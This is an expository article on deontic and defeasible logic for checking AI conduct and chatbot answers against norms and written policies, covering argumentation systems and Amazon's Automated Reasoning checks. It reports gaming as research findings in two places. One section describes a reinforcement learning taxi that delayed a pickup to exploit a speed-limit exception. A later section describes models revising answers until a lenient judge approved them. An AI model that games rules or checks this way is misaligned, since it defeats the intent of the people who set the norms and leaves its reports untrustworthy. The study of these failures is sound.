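In classical logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. For a woman who keeps all her promises, "if you break a promise, you ought to apologise" is therefore true, but so is "if you break a promise, you ought to burn down your friend's house". *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) rejects this conditional for expressing conditional norms for this reason. The conditional also doesn't allow exceptions, because in classical logic a new fact never removes a conclusion.

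### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a deeper problem. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which are what people ought to do once they have broken some other norm. Fines, damages and apologies depend on norms of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a version with a promise. You have promised to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. You ought to keep the promise. It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise on Saturday. If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise. In fact, you don't keep it.

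Standard deontic logic, also called KD, adds an operator O ("it ought to be that") to classical logic. It takes its name from two axioms:

```
K:  O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
D:  ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p)
```

K carries obligations across an obligatory if-then, and D rules out contradictory obligations. With k for "you keep the promise" and a for "you apologise", the four statements become lines 1 to 4, and the rest follows:

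```
1.  O k
2.  O(k → ¬a)
3.  ¬k → O a
4.  ¬k
5.  O k → O ¬a       from 2, by K
6.  O ¬a             from 1 and 5
7.  O a              from 3 and 4
8.  O a ∧ O ¬a       from 6 and 7, contradicting D
```

The four English sentences describe an ordinary lapse and seem consistent, but a solver that used KD would derive every statement from them.

The quick repairs don't work. Dropping D removes the formal contradiction, but line 8 still follows, and in any logic of this family a single pair of conflicting obligations makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 3 in the same form as line 2, as O(¬k → a), makes it redundant. It then follows from line 1, as does O(¬k → anything), so it doesn't express a specific duty to apologise. Rewriting line 2 as k → O ¬a makes that line redundant too, because it follows from line 4 alone. The original version also implies O(k ∧ a), an obligation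 to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

What does work is to treat conditional obligation as a basic notion instead of assembling it from O and the arrow. O(B/A) means that B is obligatory given A. One common definition ranks the possible situations from best to worst and counts O(B/A) as true when B holds in the best situations where A holds. Here the ranking could be:

1. You keep the promise and don't apologise.
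2. You keep the promise and apologise anyway.
3. You break the promise and apologise.
4. You break the promise and don't apologise.

The best situation overall is one where you keep the promise and don't apologise. Among situations where you break it, the best is one where you apologise. All three obligations are therefore true together, and breaking the promise puts you in a lower-ranked situation without making any of them false. "Apologise" and "don't apologise" don't conflict because they apply under different conditions.

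A person on Saturday still wants to know what to do, so the logic must derive a plain obligation from a conditional one. Engesser and Ciabattoni note that logics based on such rankings struggle with this step. If a program may take it freely, from both facts and other obligations, lines 6 and 7 follow again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a solution by the logicians Carmo and Jones, who allow an actual obligation only when its condition is already settled and the person can still either comply or not. On their account, once you have decided to stay at home on Friday, you actually ought to apologise, while ideally you ought to keep the promise and not apologise. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that Carmo and Jones leave unclear which of them should guide action.

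A program must also distinguish a broken promise from an exception. When Anna stopped for the injured cyclist, her promise no longer bound her, so she did nothing wrong. When you stay at home on Friday, your promise still binds you, so you owe an apology. A program that treated every departure from a norm as an exception would never find a violation, so it could never impose a fine.

### Rules that can lose

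Defeasible deontic logic, into which Horner and colleagues translated the telecommunications code, is designed for exceptions. Its basic units are literals, meaning atoms or their negations. A deontic literal is a literal with [O], [F] or [P] in front of it. Every rule has the form

```
r:  a1, ..., an  ⇒  c
```

where r is the rule's name and each premise and the conclusion are literals or deontic literals. The ranking that decides between conflicting rules is called the superiority relation and consists of pairs such as r2 > r1.

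To prove a conclusion, the program has to meet two conditions:

1. At least one rule for the conclusion applies, which means that the program has established all of its premises.
2. Every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or loses to an applicable rule that ranks above it.

The proof condition is demanding because a single applicable opposing rule blocks a conclusion if nothing outranks that rule. The condition also means that a conclusion can be lost when a new fact makes an opposing rule applicable.

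### The passenger denied boarding

A real refund policy shows the difference this makes. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a commercial service from Amazon that translates a company's policy into strict logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. They tried it on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Near the beginning, the policy denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. Further on, it lists special circumstances in which such passengers may get one after all. The automatic translation missed the connection and produced two unqualified rules:

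```
(operated ∧ ¬travelled) → ¬eligible
deniedBoarding → eligible
```

In the test question, a passenger's flight operated, but she did not travel because staff denied her boarding. The chatbot answered that she was eligible. The no-travel rule implies that she is not eligible, and the denied-boarding rule implies that she is. Taken literally, the rules therefore imply that airlines never deny anyone boarding on a flight that then operates. Her three facts contradict this, so the checker reported "Impossible".

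The checker looks for this kind of contradiction before it judges whether an answer is valid, because the passenger's facts and the rules together imply both "eligible" and "not eligible". Without this step, the chatbot's answer would count as both valid and invalid. The checker also returned the two clashing rules, so the reviewer knew where to look. An and colleagues found that missed exceptions from another part of the document were a recurring cause of "Impossible" verdicts.

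In defeasible deontic logic, the same policy could read:

```
f1:  operated, ¬travelled  ⇒  ¬eligible
f2:  deniedBoarding        ⇒  eligible
f3:  eligible              ⇒  [O] payRefund
f2 > f1
```

The program proves that the passenger is eligible because f2 applies and the only opposing rule, f1, also applies but ranks below f2. This makes f3 applicable, and since no rule opposes f3, the airline is obliged to pay. The program cannot prove that she is *not* eligible, because f2 opposes that conclusion and no rule ranks above f2.

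The stated priority does part of the work and the switch to defeasible rules does the rest, as a comparison of three passengers shows:

| Passenger | Strict rules | Defeasible rules, no priority | Defeasible rules, f2 > f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overslept, flight operated | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Denied boarding, flight operated | Impossible | No conclusion | Eligible |
| Denied boarding, flight then cancelled | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

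One can also repair the strict version by adding "and was not denied boarding" to the conditions of the no-travel rule, but each further special circumstance requires another rewrite, until the rule no longer resembles the sentence in the policy. With a priority, the general rule stays as the airline wrote it.

Amazon's service has its users revise the strict rules. For the Ryanair policy, this took several hours. The service then approved 20 of 44 correct answers in a test suite, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from two. The reviewers also resolved ambiguities in the policy, so the gain doesn't come from exceptions alone. They held back only about a third of the tests while revising.

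### Which arguments stand

The proof condition already resembles a debate, in which a conclusion has to survive every objection. Argumentation frameworks make the debate explicit. The procedure that settled Anna's morning starts from arguments that nothing attacks, so it needs a fuller definition for arguments that attack each other in a circle. The standard one goes back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. A labelling gives every argument in the framework one of three labels:

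- An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out.
- It is *out* if at least one attacker is in.
- It is *undecided* otherwise.

Several labellings may satisfy these conditions. The grounded labelling is the most cautious, as it labels the fewest arguments "in". The procedure from Anna's case computes this labelling if the program then marks any remaining arguments "undecided".

Suppose the airline disputes what happened at the gate. There are four arguments:

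- A: She gets no refund, because the flight operated and she did not travel.
- B: She gets a refund, because staff denied her boarding.
- C: Nobody denied her boarding, because the gate agent noted that she came after the gate had closed.
- D: The note is wrong, because the scanner recorded her boarding pass twenty minutes before the gate closed.

A and B attack each other, C attacks B, and D attacks C. Nothing attacks D, so D is in and C is out. Neither A nor B can be in until the other is out, so both stay undecided, and the grounded labelling accepts only D.

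A less cautious definition uses *preferred extensions*, the largest sets whose arguments don't attack each other and counter every attack from outside the set. Here there are two, {A, D} and {B, D}. Each is a coherent position on the case, and the framework alone doesn't determine which to adopt.

A priority resolves the conflict by determining which attacks succeed. A's attack on B fails if B ranks strictly above A. B relies on f2 and A on f1, so the airline's priority of f2 over f1 cancels A's attack on B and leaves B's attack on A in place. The program now labels D in, C out, B in and A out, and the passenger gets her refund.

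Priorities should not cancel every attack. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) distinguishes three kinds. A rebuttal contradicts another argument's conclusion, as A and B contradict each other's. An undermining attack contradicts a premise, in C's case that staff denied the passenger boarding. An undercutting attack challenges the inference from the premises to the conclusion, not the premises themselves. Ranking one refund rule above another resolves the conflict between A and B but provides no evidence about what happened at the gate, so C's attack should succeed or fail on the facts.

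Cancelling an attack is also risky when the attacked argument doesn't attack back. In the refund case, B still attacks A, so the program can't accept both. If B didn't attack A, cancelling A's attack would let the program accept both arguments even though they conflict.

### Norms from several parties

An airline's policy has one author, but a device in someone's home is subject to the law and to the wishes of both the people who live there and the company that made it. Liao and colleagues propose Jiminy, an adviser for such devices named after Pinocchio's cricket, to which each party supplies its own norms. They deliberately avoid a majority vote, and they don't want to rank one party above the others in every case.

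Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Five arguments bear on the decision:

- A (parents): The parents should deal with bad behaviour, and once they know of it, the home should not call the police.
- B (law): Smoking marijuana is illegal for a minor, and the home should report illegal behaviour to the police.
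- C (manufacturer): The home should protect its customers' privacy and not report them unless the law requires it.
- D (teenager): If the marijuana is for a medical purpose, it doesn't follow that smoking it is illegal.
- E (observation): The smoking is recreational.

E defeats D, so the teenager's defence fails. B conflicts with A and C, which leaves two preferred extensions. {B, E} means calling the police, and {A, C, E} means not calling them.

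Jiminy chooses between the positions by comparing the values each promotes. Liao and colleagues assume that legality ranks first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Calling the police promotes legality and health, while the other position promotes everything except legality. Under their democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every value in the other set, so the home calls the police. Their elitist principle in effect compares the lowest-ranked value in each set. That value is health in both, so the sets tie and the principle doesn't determine what the home should do.

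The verdict in the example therefore depends heavily on choices made outside the argument. Swapping the top two values, so that responsibility comes before legality, reverses the verdict under the democratic principle, even though every argument and attack stays the same. Liao and colleagues say that they take the ranking as given.

A later version of Jiminy postpones the ranking for as long as possible. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, illustrate it with a smart speaker, made by a firm registered in Norway, that overhears a threat. Jiminy first examines each party's norms separately, then considers all their arguments together. If needed, it then combines norms from different parties into new arguments. For example, the law requires businesses in Norway to follow the EU's data protection regulation, and the manufacturer contributes the rule that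 a firm registered in Norway counts as a business there. Together they imply a duty that neither party's norms imply alone.

Jiminy ranks the parties only if a dilemma remains, and the ranking depends on the situation. The law outranks the manufacturer when the speaker collects data. The law also outranks the users when the speaker finds a threat; otherwise, the users outrank the law. In the example, the ranking reduces three coherent positions to one, in which the manufacturer obeys the law, including the data protection regulation, and the speaker reports the threat. The ranking overrides the manufacturer's rule that the speaker should collect data without permission when it finds a threat.

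### Training an agent on argued norms

Jiminy decides before the device acts. Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that it therefore has to do heavy computation in real time, cannot learn from how its advice turns out, and may avoid a small violation now in a way that leads to a worse one later. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis moves the argumentation into training instead.

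The resulting system, π-NoCCHIO, supervises a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. After each action, a symbolic judge assesses the result:

1. It turns the state of the world into simple facts, such as "on the road" or "in the city".
2. A model of each party, called an avatar, contributes the arguments that it considers relevant to each norm.
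3. The judge builds one graph per norm and computes which arguments it accepts, with the norm itself as one of them. If the norm is undecided because two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can cancel one of the attacks.
4. If the norm stands and the agent has not complied, the judge records a violation.

Suppose an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may make short stops, which attacks the norm. The police avatar argues that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the exception. The judge accepts the argument about the parking space and rejects the exception, so the norm stands and the taxi has violated it. If a norm remains undecided even after the ranking, the judge records no violation. Favouring the agent in this way is easy to accept for parking but would be much harder to defend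 for a norm that protects life.

The agent learns separate estimates of each action's expected reward and expected number of norm violations. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi has a customer waiting nearby. Stopping on the spot has an expected reward of 100 and driving at 70 km/h has 80, but each violates a norm. Driving at 50 km/h has an expected reward of 60 and driving at 30 km/h has 40, and neither violates a norm, so the taxi drives at 50. Alcaraz warns against subtracting a penalty from the reward instead, because a large enough fare would then make any violation worthwhile.

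The experiments used a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the agent earned 77 points without a violation, compared with a best possible violation-free score of 79. It also adapted when the researcher randomly switched off the exception to the speed limit during training. A more lenient version, which tolerated one violation, cut across the pavement in layouts where this earned a higher reward, while the strict version did not.

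These results show that the parts work together in a very small world. Alcaraz wrote the grid's norms and arguments by hand and compared only two variants of the same system, so the results don't show whether arguing about norms produces better behaviour than a simpler list of rules and exceptions would.

In one variant, waiting before the pickup carried no penalty. The speed limit had an exception for a taxi that was running late with a passenger in the evening. The agent learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger so that it could drive fast. It reached the best possible score, 140.5, with no violations. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and doubts that more careful drafting will prevent it, because flaws in software often go unnoticed. The symbolic judge applied the exception correctly every time, but it evaluated each moment separately, and no norm forbade the agent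 from creating the circumstances that excused its speeding.

After training, the avatars are no longer needed, so a company can remove them and keep its private rules secret. Investigators can reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied. But on the road, the taxi chooses its actions using the learned estimates, not the arguments. The reconnected avatars can therefore show that the taxi broke a norm in force, but they do not faithfully explain why.

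### Who sets the priorities

In all these systems, someone has to supply the priorities. Lawyers traditionally rank a higher authority above a lower one, a later rule above an earlier one and a specific rule above a general one, but these principles do not settle the order of Ryanair's two refund rules. Both rules come from the same document, and formally neither is a special case of the other, since "denied boarding" does not include the condition that the flight operated. A person ranks them by understanding that the airline meant its list of special circumstances as exceptions. The priority f2 > f1 is therefore an interpretation of the policy, as are the rules themselves.

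When several parties are involved, the question becomes political. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the parties have no control over how Jiminy uses their norms. They propose replacing Jiminy with a dialogue in which each party's avatar chooses what to argue and when to concede. This would also address Alcaraz's worry that parties who must disclose everything in advance will hold back their real rules. But the dialogue would favour the party with the most skilful avatar, and someone would still have to write its rules.

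Another option is to argue about the priorities themselves, as *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning* (Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda) does for medical decisions. A language model organises published evidence using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the data behind it, the warrant that connects them, and the qualifications and rebuttals that limit it. Fixed code then weighs the reasons for and against a treatment. If these don't settle the matter, the code looks for reasons to give some of them more or less weight and, if necessary, for a further level of reasons about those.

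One example is semaglutide, a drug that reduced weight by 14.9% on average in a trial of adults with obesity. For a patient with obesity and no other condition, the system has no reason against the drug, so it recommends prescribing it. If the patient also has a digestive condition, there is a reason against it, because the drug can cause digestive problems. At the next level, the system would normally give more weight to a trial's main result than to its secondary safety observations, but this patient's condition makes those observations especially relevant. No further reason resolves the conflict, so the system returns "undecided" and leaves the choice to the doctor.

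For a patient with a history of depression, the reason against the drug is a set of conflicting reports of psychiatric side effects. This evidence is weaker than the digestive data, yet here the system recommends withholding the drug. A rule at the third level favours caution when a patient is vulnerable to an "existentially severe" harm, and the system puts psychiatric harm in that category but not digestive problems. That classification alone explains why the two patients are treated differently. A doctor who disagrees can find it and dispute it, which is an advantage over a bare recommendation. But the chain of priorities still ends in a judgement that somebody wrote down. Marcos and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration and have not yet tested the system.

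### When the facts are uncertain

A priority settles a conflict only once the program knows which rules apply. Suppose the airline's records don't show why a passenger failed to travel. In the defeasible version, f2 doesn't apply because nobody has established that staff denied her boarding, so f1 decides the case and she gets no refund. The strict version, with "and was not denied boarding" added, leaves the case open because it implies neither that she is eligible nor that she is ineligible. The versions agree when the records are complete, but when they are incomplete, the defeasible one puts the burden of proof on the passenger. An airline might choose that deliberately, or it could end up with it because the programmer preferred tidy rules.

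In the smart home, missing evidence has the opposite effect. The teenager's argument assumes that the marijuana is medicinal, and that assumption stands until something refutes it. If the sensor data did not show what the marijuana was for, there would be no argument E. D would then defeat the legal argument without any need to rank the values, and the home would not call the police.

Some norms depend on what a person believes as well as on the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni have developed a logic for such norms. It allows direct conflicts, so the same act can be both obligatory and forbidden without every other conclusion following. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision that violates norms with the lowest total weight. Many small violations can therefore outweigh one large one, which is impossible under a strict ranking of norms.

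A hotel night guard might have two norms. He must sound the alarm if there is a fire, with a weight of 10, and he must not sound it at night, with a weight of 1. One night there is a fire, but he believes there isn't. Given his beliefs, he should stay silent, because silence violates neither norm and sounding the alarm violates the second. Given the facts, he should sound the alarm, because silence violates the first norm, which has more weight. Engesser and Ciabattoni call deciding by beliefs subjective optimisation and deciding by facts objective optimisation. They prove that the two coincide under certain conditions on the norms and on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, and that standard optimisation software can then find the best decision.

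The hotel could instead require the guard to sound the alarm whenever he considers a fire possible. If he smells smoke and isn't sure, silence now carries a penalty of 10 and sounding the alarm a penalty of 1, whether or not there is a fire, so he can work out what to do from what he knows. But a guard who confidently and wrongly rules out a fire would comply with the new norm by doing nothing. If the hotel wants to hold him responsible for that mistake, it needs another norm about how carefully he must check.

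## Checking answers against a written policy

A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers has usually written down its rules, in a refund policy or a staff handbook, but the chatbot may still misstate them. Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), the Amazon service that found the clash between Ryanair's two refund rules, compares each answer with a formal version of the document. The service only checks the finished text, and the company decides what to do with the result.

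### Building and vetting the policy model

An and colleagues, who built ARc, call the formal version of the document a policy model. It consists of a list of variables, each described in English, and rules written in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers. ARc splits the document into passages. In each passage, a language model picks out the statements it can formalise and writes variables and rules for them. If the result is malformed, the language model receives the error message and tries again.

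ARc then has to merge the passages. Models can give the same thing several names, as Horner and colleagues found with the telecommunications code, so ARc groups variables with similar meanings and gives each group a single name. It also renames variables that share a name but mean different things. From one 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

According to *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, the English descriptions of variables are the most important factor in translating answers accurately. If the variable tenureMonths is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a model may fail to turn "2 years" into 24 months. A better description includes instructions to convert years into months and to enter 0 for new staff.

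The first draft of a policy model can contain errors and omissions, so ARc automatically checks it for unused variables and contradictory rules. People can also read the rules, either in SMT-LIB or in English sentences generated from fixed templates, and describe any mistake in their own words. A language model then edits the rules.

Reading 1,467 rules is impractical, so ARc also supports two kinds of test. In the first, the user writes a question and an answer and states the verdict ARc should return. A different verdict points to a mistake in the rules or in the translation of the test. In the second, the solver generates a situation from the rules, such as an employee with three months' service who qualifies for parental leave, and the user decides whether the policy allows it. This test involves no translation by a language model, so any mismatch must come from the rules.

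In June 2026, AWS added a tool that automates some of this work. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes how the system can now work out which changes would make a policy pass the user's tests. This saves labour, but tests that have shaped the rules no longer measure how good the rules are, so the company needs fresh ones. Somebody also still has to check that a repair matches the document as well as passing the tests.

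### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that she works full-time and has been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. ARc translates the exchange into premises (she is full-time, and her tenure is 18 months) and a conclusion (she is eligible). A longer answer may produce several such pairs.

Because translation is the step most likely to go wrong, three language models do it independently. A solver then compares their translations by logical meaning rather than form. For a pair with premises P and conclusion C, the confidence score is the share of the translations that imply "if P, then C". A translation counts only if it leaves P possible, because otherwise it would imply "if P, then C" for any C, just as any statement of the form "if you break a promise, then C" is true of someone who never breaks one.

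By default, all three translations must agree. If two models read the chatbot's answer as "she is eligible" and one reads it as "she is not eligible", ARc has two competing pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3, and reports that the text is ambiguous. If the models agree, the solver tests the pair against the rules of the policy model, called M in this table:

| Verdict | Condition | What AWS recommends |
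|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C | Send the answer |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open | Add the missing condition, ask the customer, or send the answer with a caveat |
| Impossible | M contradicts P | Look for a contradiction in the question or in the policy |
| Ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Improve the descriptions or ask the customer |
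| Untranslatable | The policy model has no variables for the text | Add variables if the text is relevant |

Another verdict covers texts that are too long or complex to process. When an answer contains several claims, the worst verdict applies to the whole answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the service reports its findings but never blocks an answer, so the protection depends on how the company's software responds to each verdict.

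When ARc judges an answer valid or invalid, it lists the rules behind the verdict, and anyone with a theorem prover can repeat the derivation. This explanation is faithful because those rules and premises produced the verdict. It doesn't explain why the chatbot answered as it did, and it is only as reliable as the translation.

A "valid" verdict also covers only the parts of a text that ARc translated. In an AWS example, a student claims they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is genuine, ARc may return "valid". It would probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but software that checks only the verdict would accept the claim.

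Agreement between three models doesn't guarantee a correct translation either, since all three may misread a sentence in the same way. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* acknowledges that a mistranslation can cause a wrong "valid" verdict as well as an "ambiguous" one. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead proposes deriving the possible meanings of a sentence by fixed linguistic rules and certifying a model's formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. The check abstains when the analysis is inconclusive. Its guarantee holds only if the rules never produce a reading that no competent speaker would accept.

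Some company rules govern the course of a conversation rather than the truth of an answer, such as a rule that the customer must explicitly confirm a booking before the system makes it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) argues that existing formal checks on AI agents' actions are sound within what they can represent, but that much of a typical policy is procedural in this way. The paper instead proposes a language model that reads the whole conversation before each action and either allows the action or states what is missing. This covers more of the policy, but the decision doesn't rely on a solver.

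### A visitor with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the "satisfiable" verdict with a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who receives a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting price with credits, in multiples of five. Each credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

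A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough. Without credits, that is correct:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

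If she uses credits, the price before tax is higher, but 15 credits cover $15 of it and cost her only $9. She pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, so she spends $32.125 before tax and just over $35.33 in all, which leaves her six cents.

ARc therefore returned "satisfiable", with one scenario where she buys no credits and can't enter, and another where she buys 15 and can. An and colleagues also asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the answer, and both called it valid. Each calculated $35.75 correctly, then dismissed credits for the plausible reason that they reduce the discount, without working out the total. Newer models may well not make this mistake.

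ARc's verdict is still milder than most people's would be. She asked whether she *can* visit, and she can, so the chatbot's "no" is wrong. ARc's notation has no quantifiers (logical symbols for "every" and "some"), so its rules can't express that *some* number of credits would get her in. They treat the number of credits as a fact she didn't mention, so the answer is undetermined.

The result also depends on what "final expense" means. ARc's calculation applies the tax to the $32.125 she spends. If the park taxed the full $38.125, credits would bring her total to about $35.94 and the chatbot's "no" would be correct. A solver can't determine which meaning the park intended, so whoever vets the policy model has to find out.

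### What 99.4% soundness means

The main test of ARc uses ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. An and colleagues took 377 correct answers and created 172 faulty ones by removing a condition, negating the claim or merging contradictory conditions. They added 14 questions that the documents don't answer. ARc built the policy models without human help and judged each of the 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

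Its recall, the share of correct answers that it approved, was 14.9%. Its false-positive rate, the share of the other items that it approved, was 1.8%. An and colleagues give most weight to a third figure, which they call soundness:

```
soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)
          = 1 − (10 / 1,689)
          = 99.4%
```

ARc was compared with several other checkers. LINC and Logic-LM, both from 2023, also translate text into logic and run a solver. The model judges are language models that read the document and the answer and give a verdict directly.

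| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 13.6% |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
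| A checker that approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |

The last row, which is not part of the published comparison, shows the weakness of this measure. A checker that never approves anything has perfect soundness because it makes no wrong approvals. An and colleagues therefore report recall alongside soundness. They prefer soundness to the share of approvals that are wrong because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. But a person who receives an approved answer wants to know whether that approval is right, and in the test about one approval in 18 was wrong.

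That proportion would change in practice because it depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. A third of the test items were faulty, but if only a tenth of a chatbot's answers were faulty and ARc's error rates stayed the same, about one approval in 76 would be wrong.

ARc's lead in soundness comes mostly from approving so few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved 671 answers, 49 of them wrongly. If a company kept only 179 of those approvals, chosen at random to match ARc's total, about 13 would be wrong and soundness would be 99.2%, above the 99% target that An and colleagues set. ARc gave 10 wrong approvals, but the difference is too small to mean much. Unlike random selection, ARc also lists the rules behind each approval.

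ARc approved 344 answers when it used one translation, 27 of them wrongly. Requiring three translations to agree cut this to 179 approvals, 10 of them wrong. A random cut to 179 would have left about 14 wrong approvals, so agreement does seem to filter out some bad translations, but it also removed almost half of the correct approvals. The three translations take 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average.

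LINC had the best soundness of the real checkers and only one wrong approval. However, it failed to formalise the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for ARc, and its recall was 6.6%. Logic-LM failed 1,149 times and still approved 33 faulty items, so using a solver evidently isn't enough to make approvals reliable.

An and colleagues note that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes that language models make. An answer with its claim negated contradicts the document outright, whereas a chatbot is more likely to overlook an exception or confuse two similar categories. ARc also made only ten wrong approvals, and because it judged every item three times, these may have come from as few as four different items.

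Amazon advertises higher accuracy than ARc achieved in the benchmark. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure. In the benchmark, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Of the benchmark rates An and colleagues report for ARc, only soundness is close to 99%. ARc could do better with a carefully vetted policy, but a buyer who reads "99% accuracy" will not expect it to withhold approval from most correct answers.

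### Revising the answers and the rules

When ARc doesn't approve an answer, a company can give the verdict and the relevant rules or scenarios to a language model that rewrites the answer, and then check the new version. An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses. After three rounds, the share of valid answers had risen from 9% to 46%.

Success depended on an answer's initial verdict. Within five rounds, 83.3% of the invalid answers and 68.8% of the satisfiable ones became valid. These verdicts come with specific information, such as the rule that an answer breaks or a scenario in which it fails. Only 40% of the untranslatable answers and 24.6% of the ambiguous ones became valid, and none of the impossible ones did. For ambiguous and untranslatable answers, the problem is often in the policy model, which may lack a variable or have two that overlap, and rewording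 the answer can't fix that.

ARc itself measured these improvements, so they show that a language model can learn to pass ARc's checks, which is not quite the same as giving better answers. In the park visitor's case, for example, "If you don't use credits, $35.40 is not enough" would count as valid, because the added condition rules out the scenario in which she gets in. But an answer that explains how to get in would be more useful to her.

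In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 revised answers on an earlier version of the benchmark with 522 items. After ten rounds, ARc approved 23.6% of the answers, up from 10.5%. A panel of three model judges then rejected about 43% of the approved answers, or 10.1% of all answers. The panel also makes mistakes, so its rejections don't show that all of those approvals were wrong, but two checkers that disagree this often can't both be reliable.

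The most informative results came from the 14 questions that human annotators said the documents don't answer. After the revisions, ARc approved an answer to one. The panel of model judges, when its own feedback guided the revisions, approved nine, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a single judge approved all 14. The sample is very small, but the results fit a plausible pattern in which a model that keeps revising eventually produces an answer that a lenient judge accepts, but is much less likely to produce one that ARc accepts.

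The other way to raise recall is to improve the rules. Revising Ryanair's refund policy raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and soundness from 96.8% to 100%. In one ambiguous passage, the policy offers a possible refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim it. No checker can get such a case right until someone with authority over the policy decides what it means.

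The perfect soundness score is based on only 18 faulty answers. A checker that wrongly approved one faulty answer in ten would still make no mistakes on 18 of them about 15% of the time. The rise in recall is more convincing, but ARc still approved fewer than half of the correct answers after people had spent hours on a single policy.

### Checking the reasoning behind a conclusion

ARc needs a written policy to check against. Some systems instead formalise the model's own reasoning, or other knowledge relevant to the case, and test whether the conclusion follows. For instance, *FoVer*, by Pei, Du and Jin, translates a model's written reasoning into first-order logic, the standard form of classical logic with quantifiers, and checks the steps with the solver Z3.

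Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* applies ValidArgLLM, a system that uses defeasible rules, to medical questions. Suppose a chatbot diagnoses gout. A language model writes out the relevant rules, for example that uneven joint inflammation with high uric acid suggests gout, that symmetrical inflammation with fever suggests immune arthritis, and that fever favours immune arthritis over gout. A solver then applies these rules to the patient's symptoms. If the result is immune arthritis, the system marks the gout diagnosis as unconfirmed.

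The comparison mainly tests consistency. If the language model has learned a false claim about gout, the claim may appear in both the rules and the diagnosis, and the two will agree.

Galitsky also uses sentence structure to decide how strong each rule should be. The main point of a sentence becomes a strict rule or fact, and supporting material becomes a defeasible rule. This can make a conclusion more certain than the evidence for it. In one of Galitsky's examples, "the patient has pneumonia" is the main point and the X-ray is the support, so the diagnosis stands even without the X-ray. But for a doctor, the X-ray is evidence for the diagnosis, so losing it should weaken the conclusion.

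The tests used three sets of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. Galitsky inserted a randomly chosen detail that didn't fit into half of the pairs, and the task was to find those pairs.

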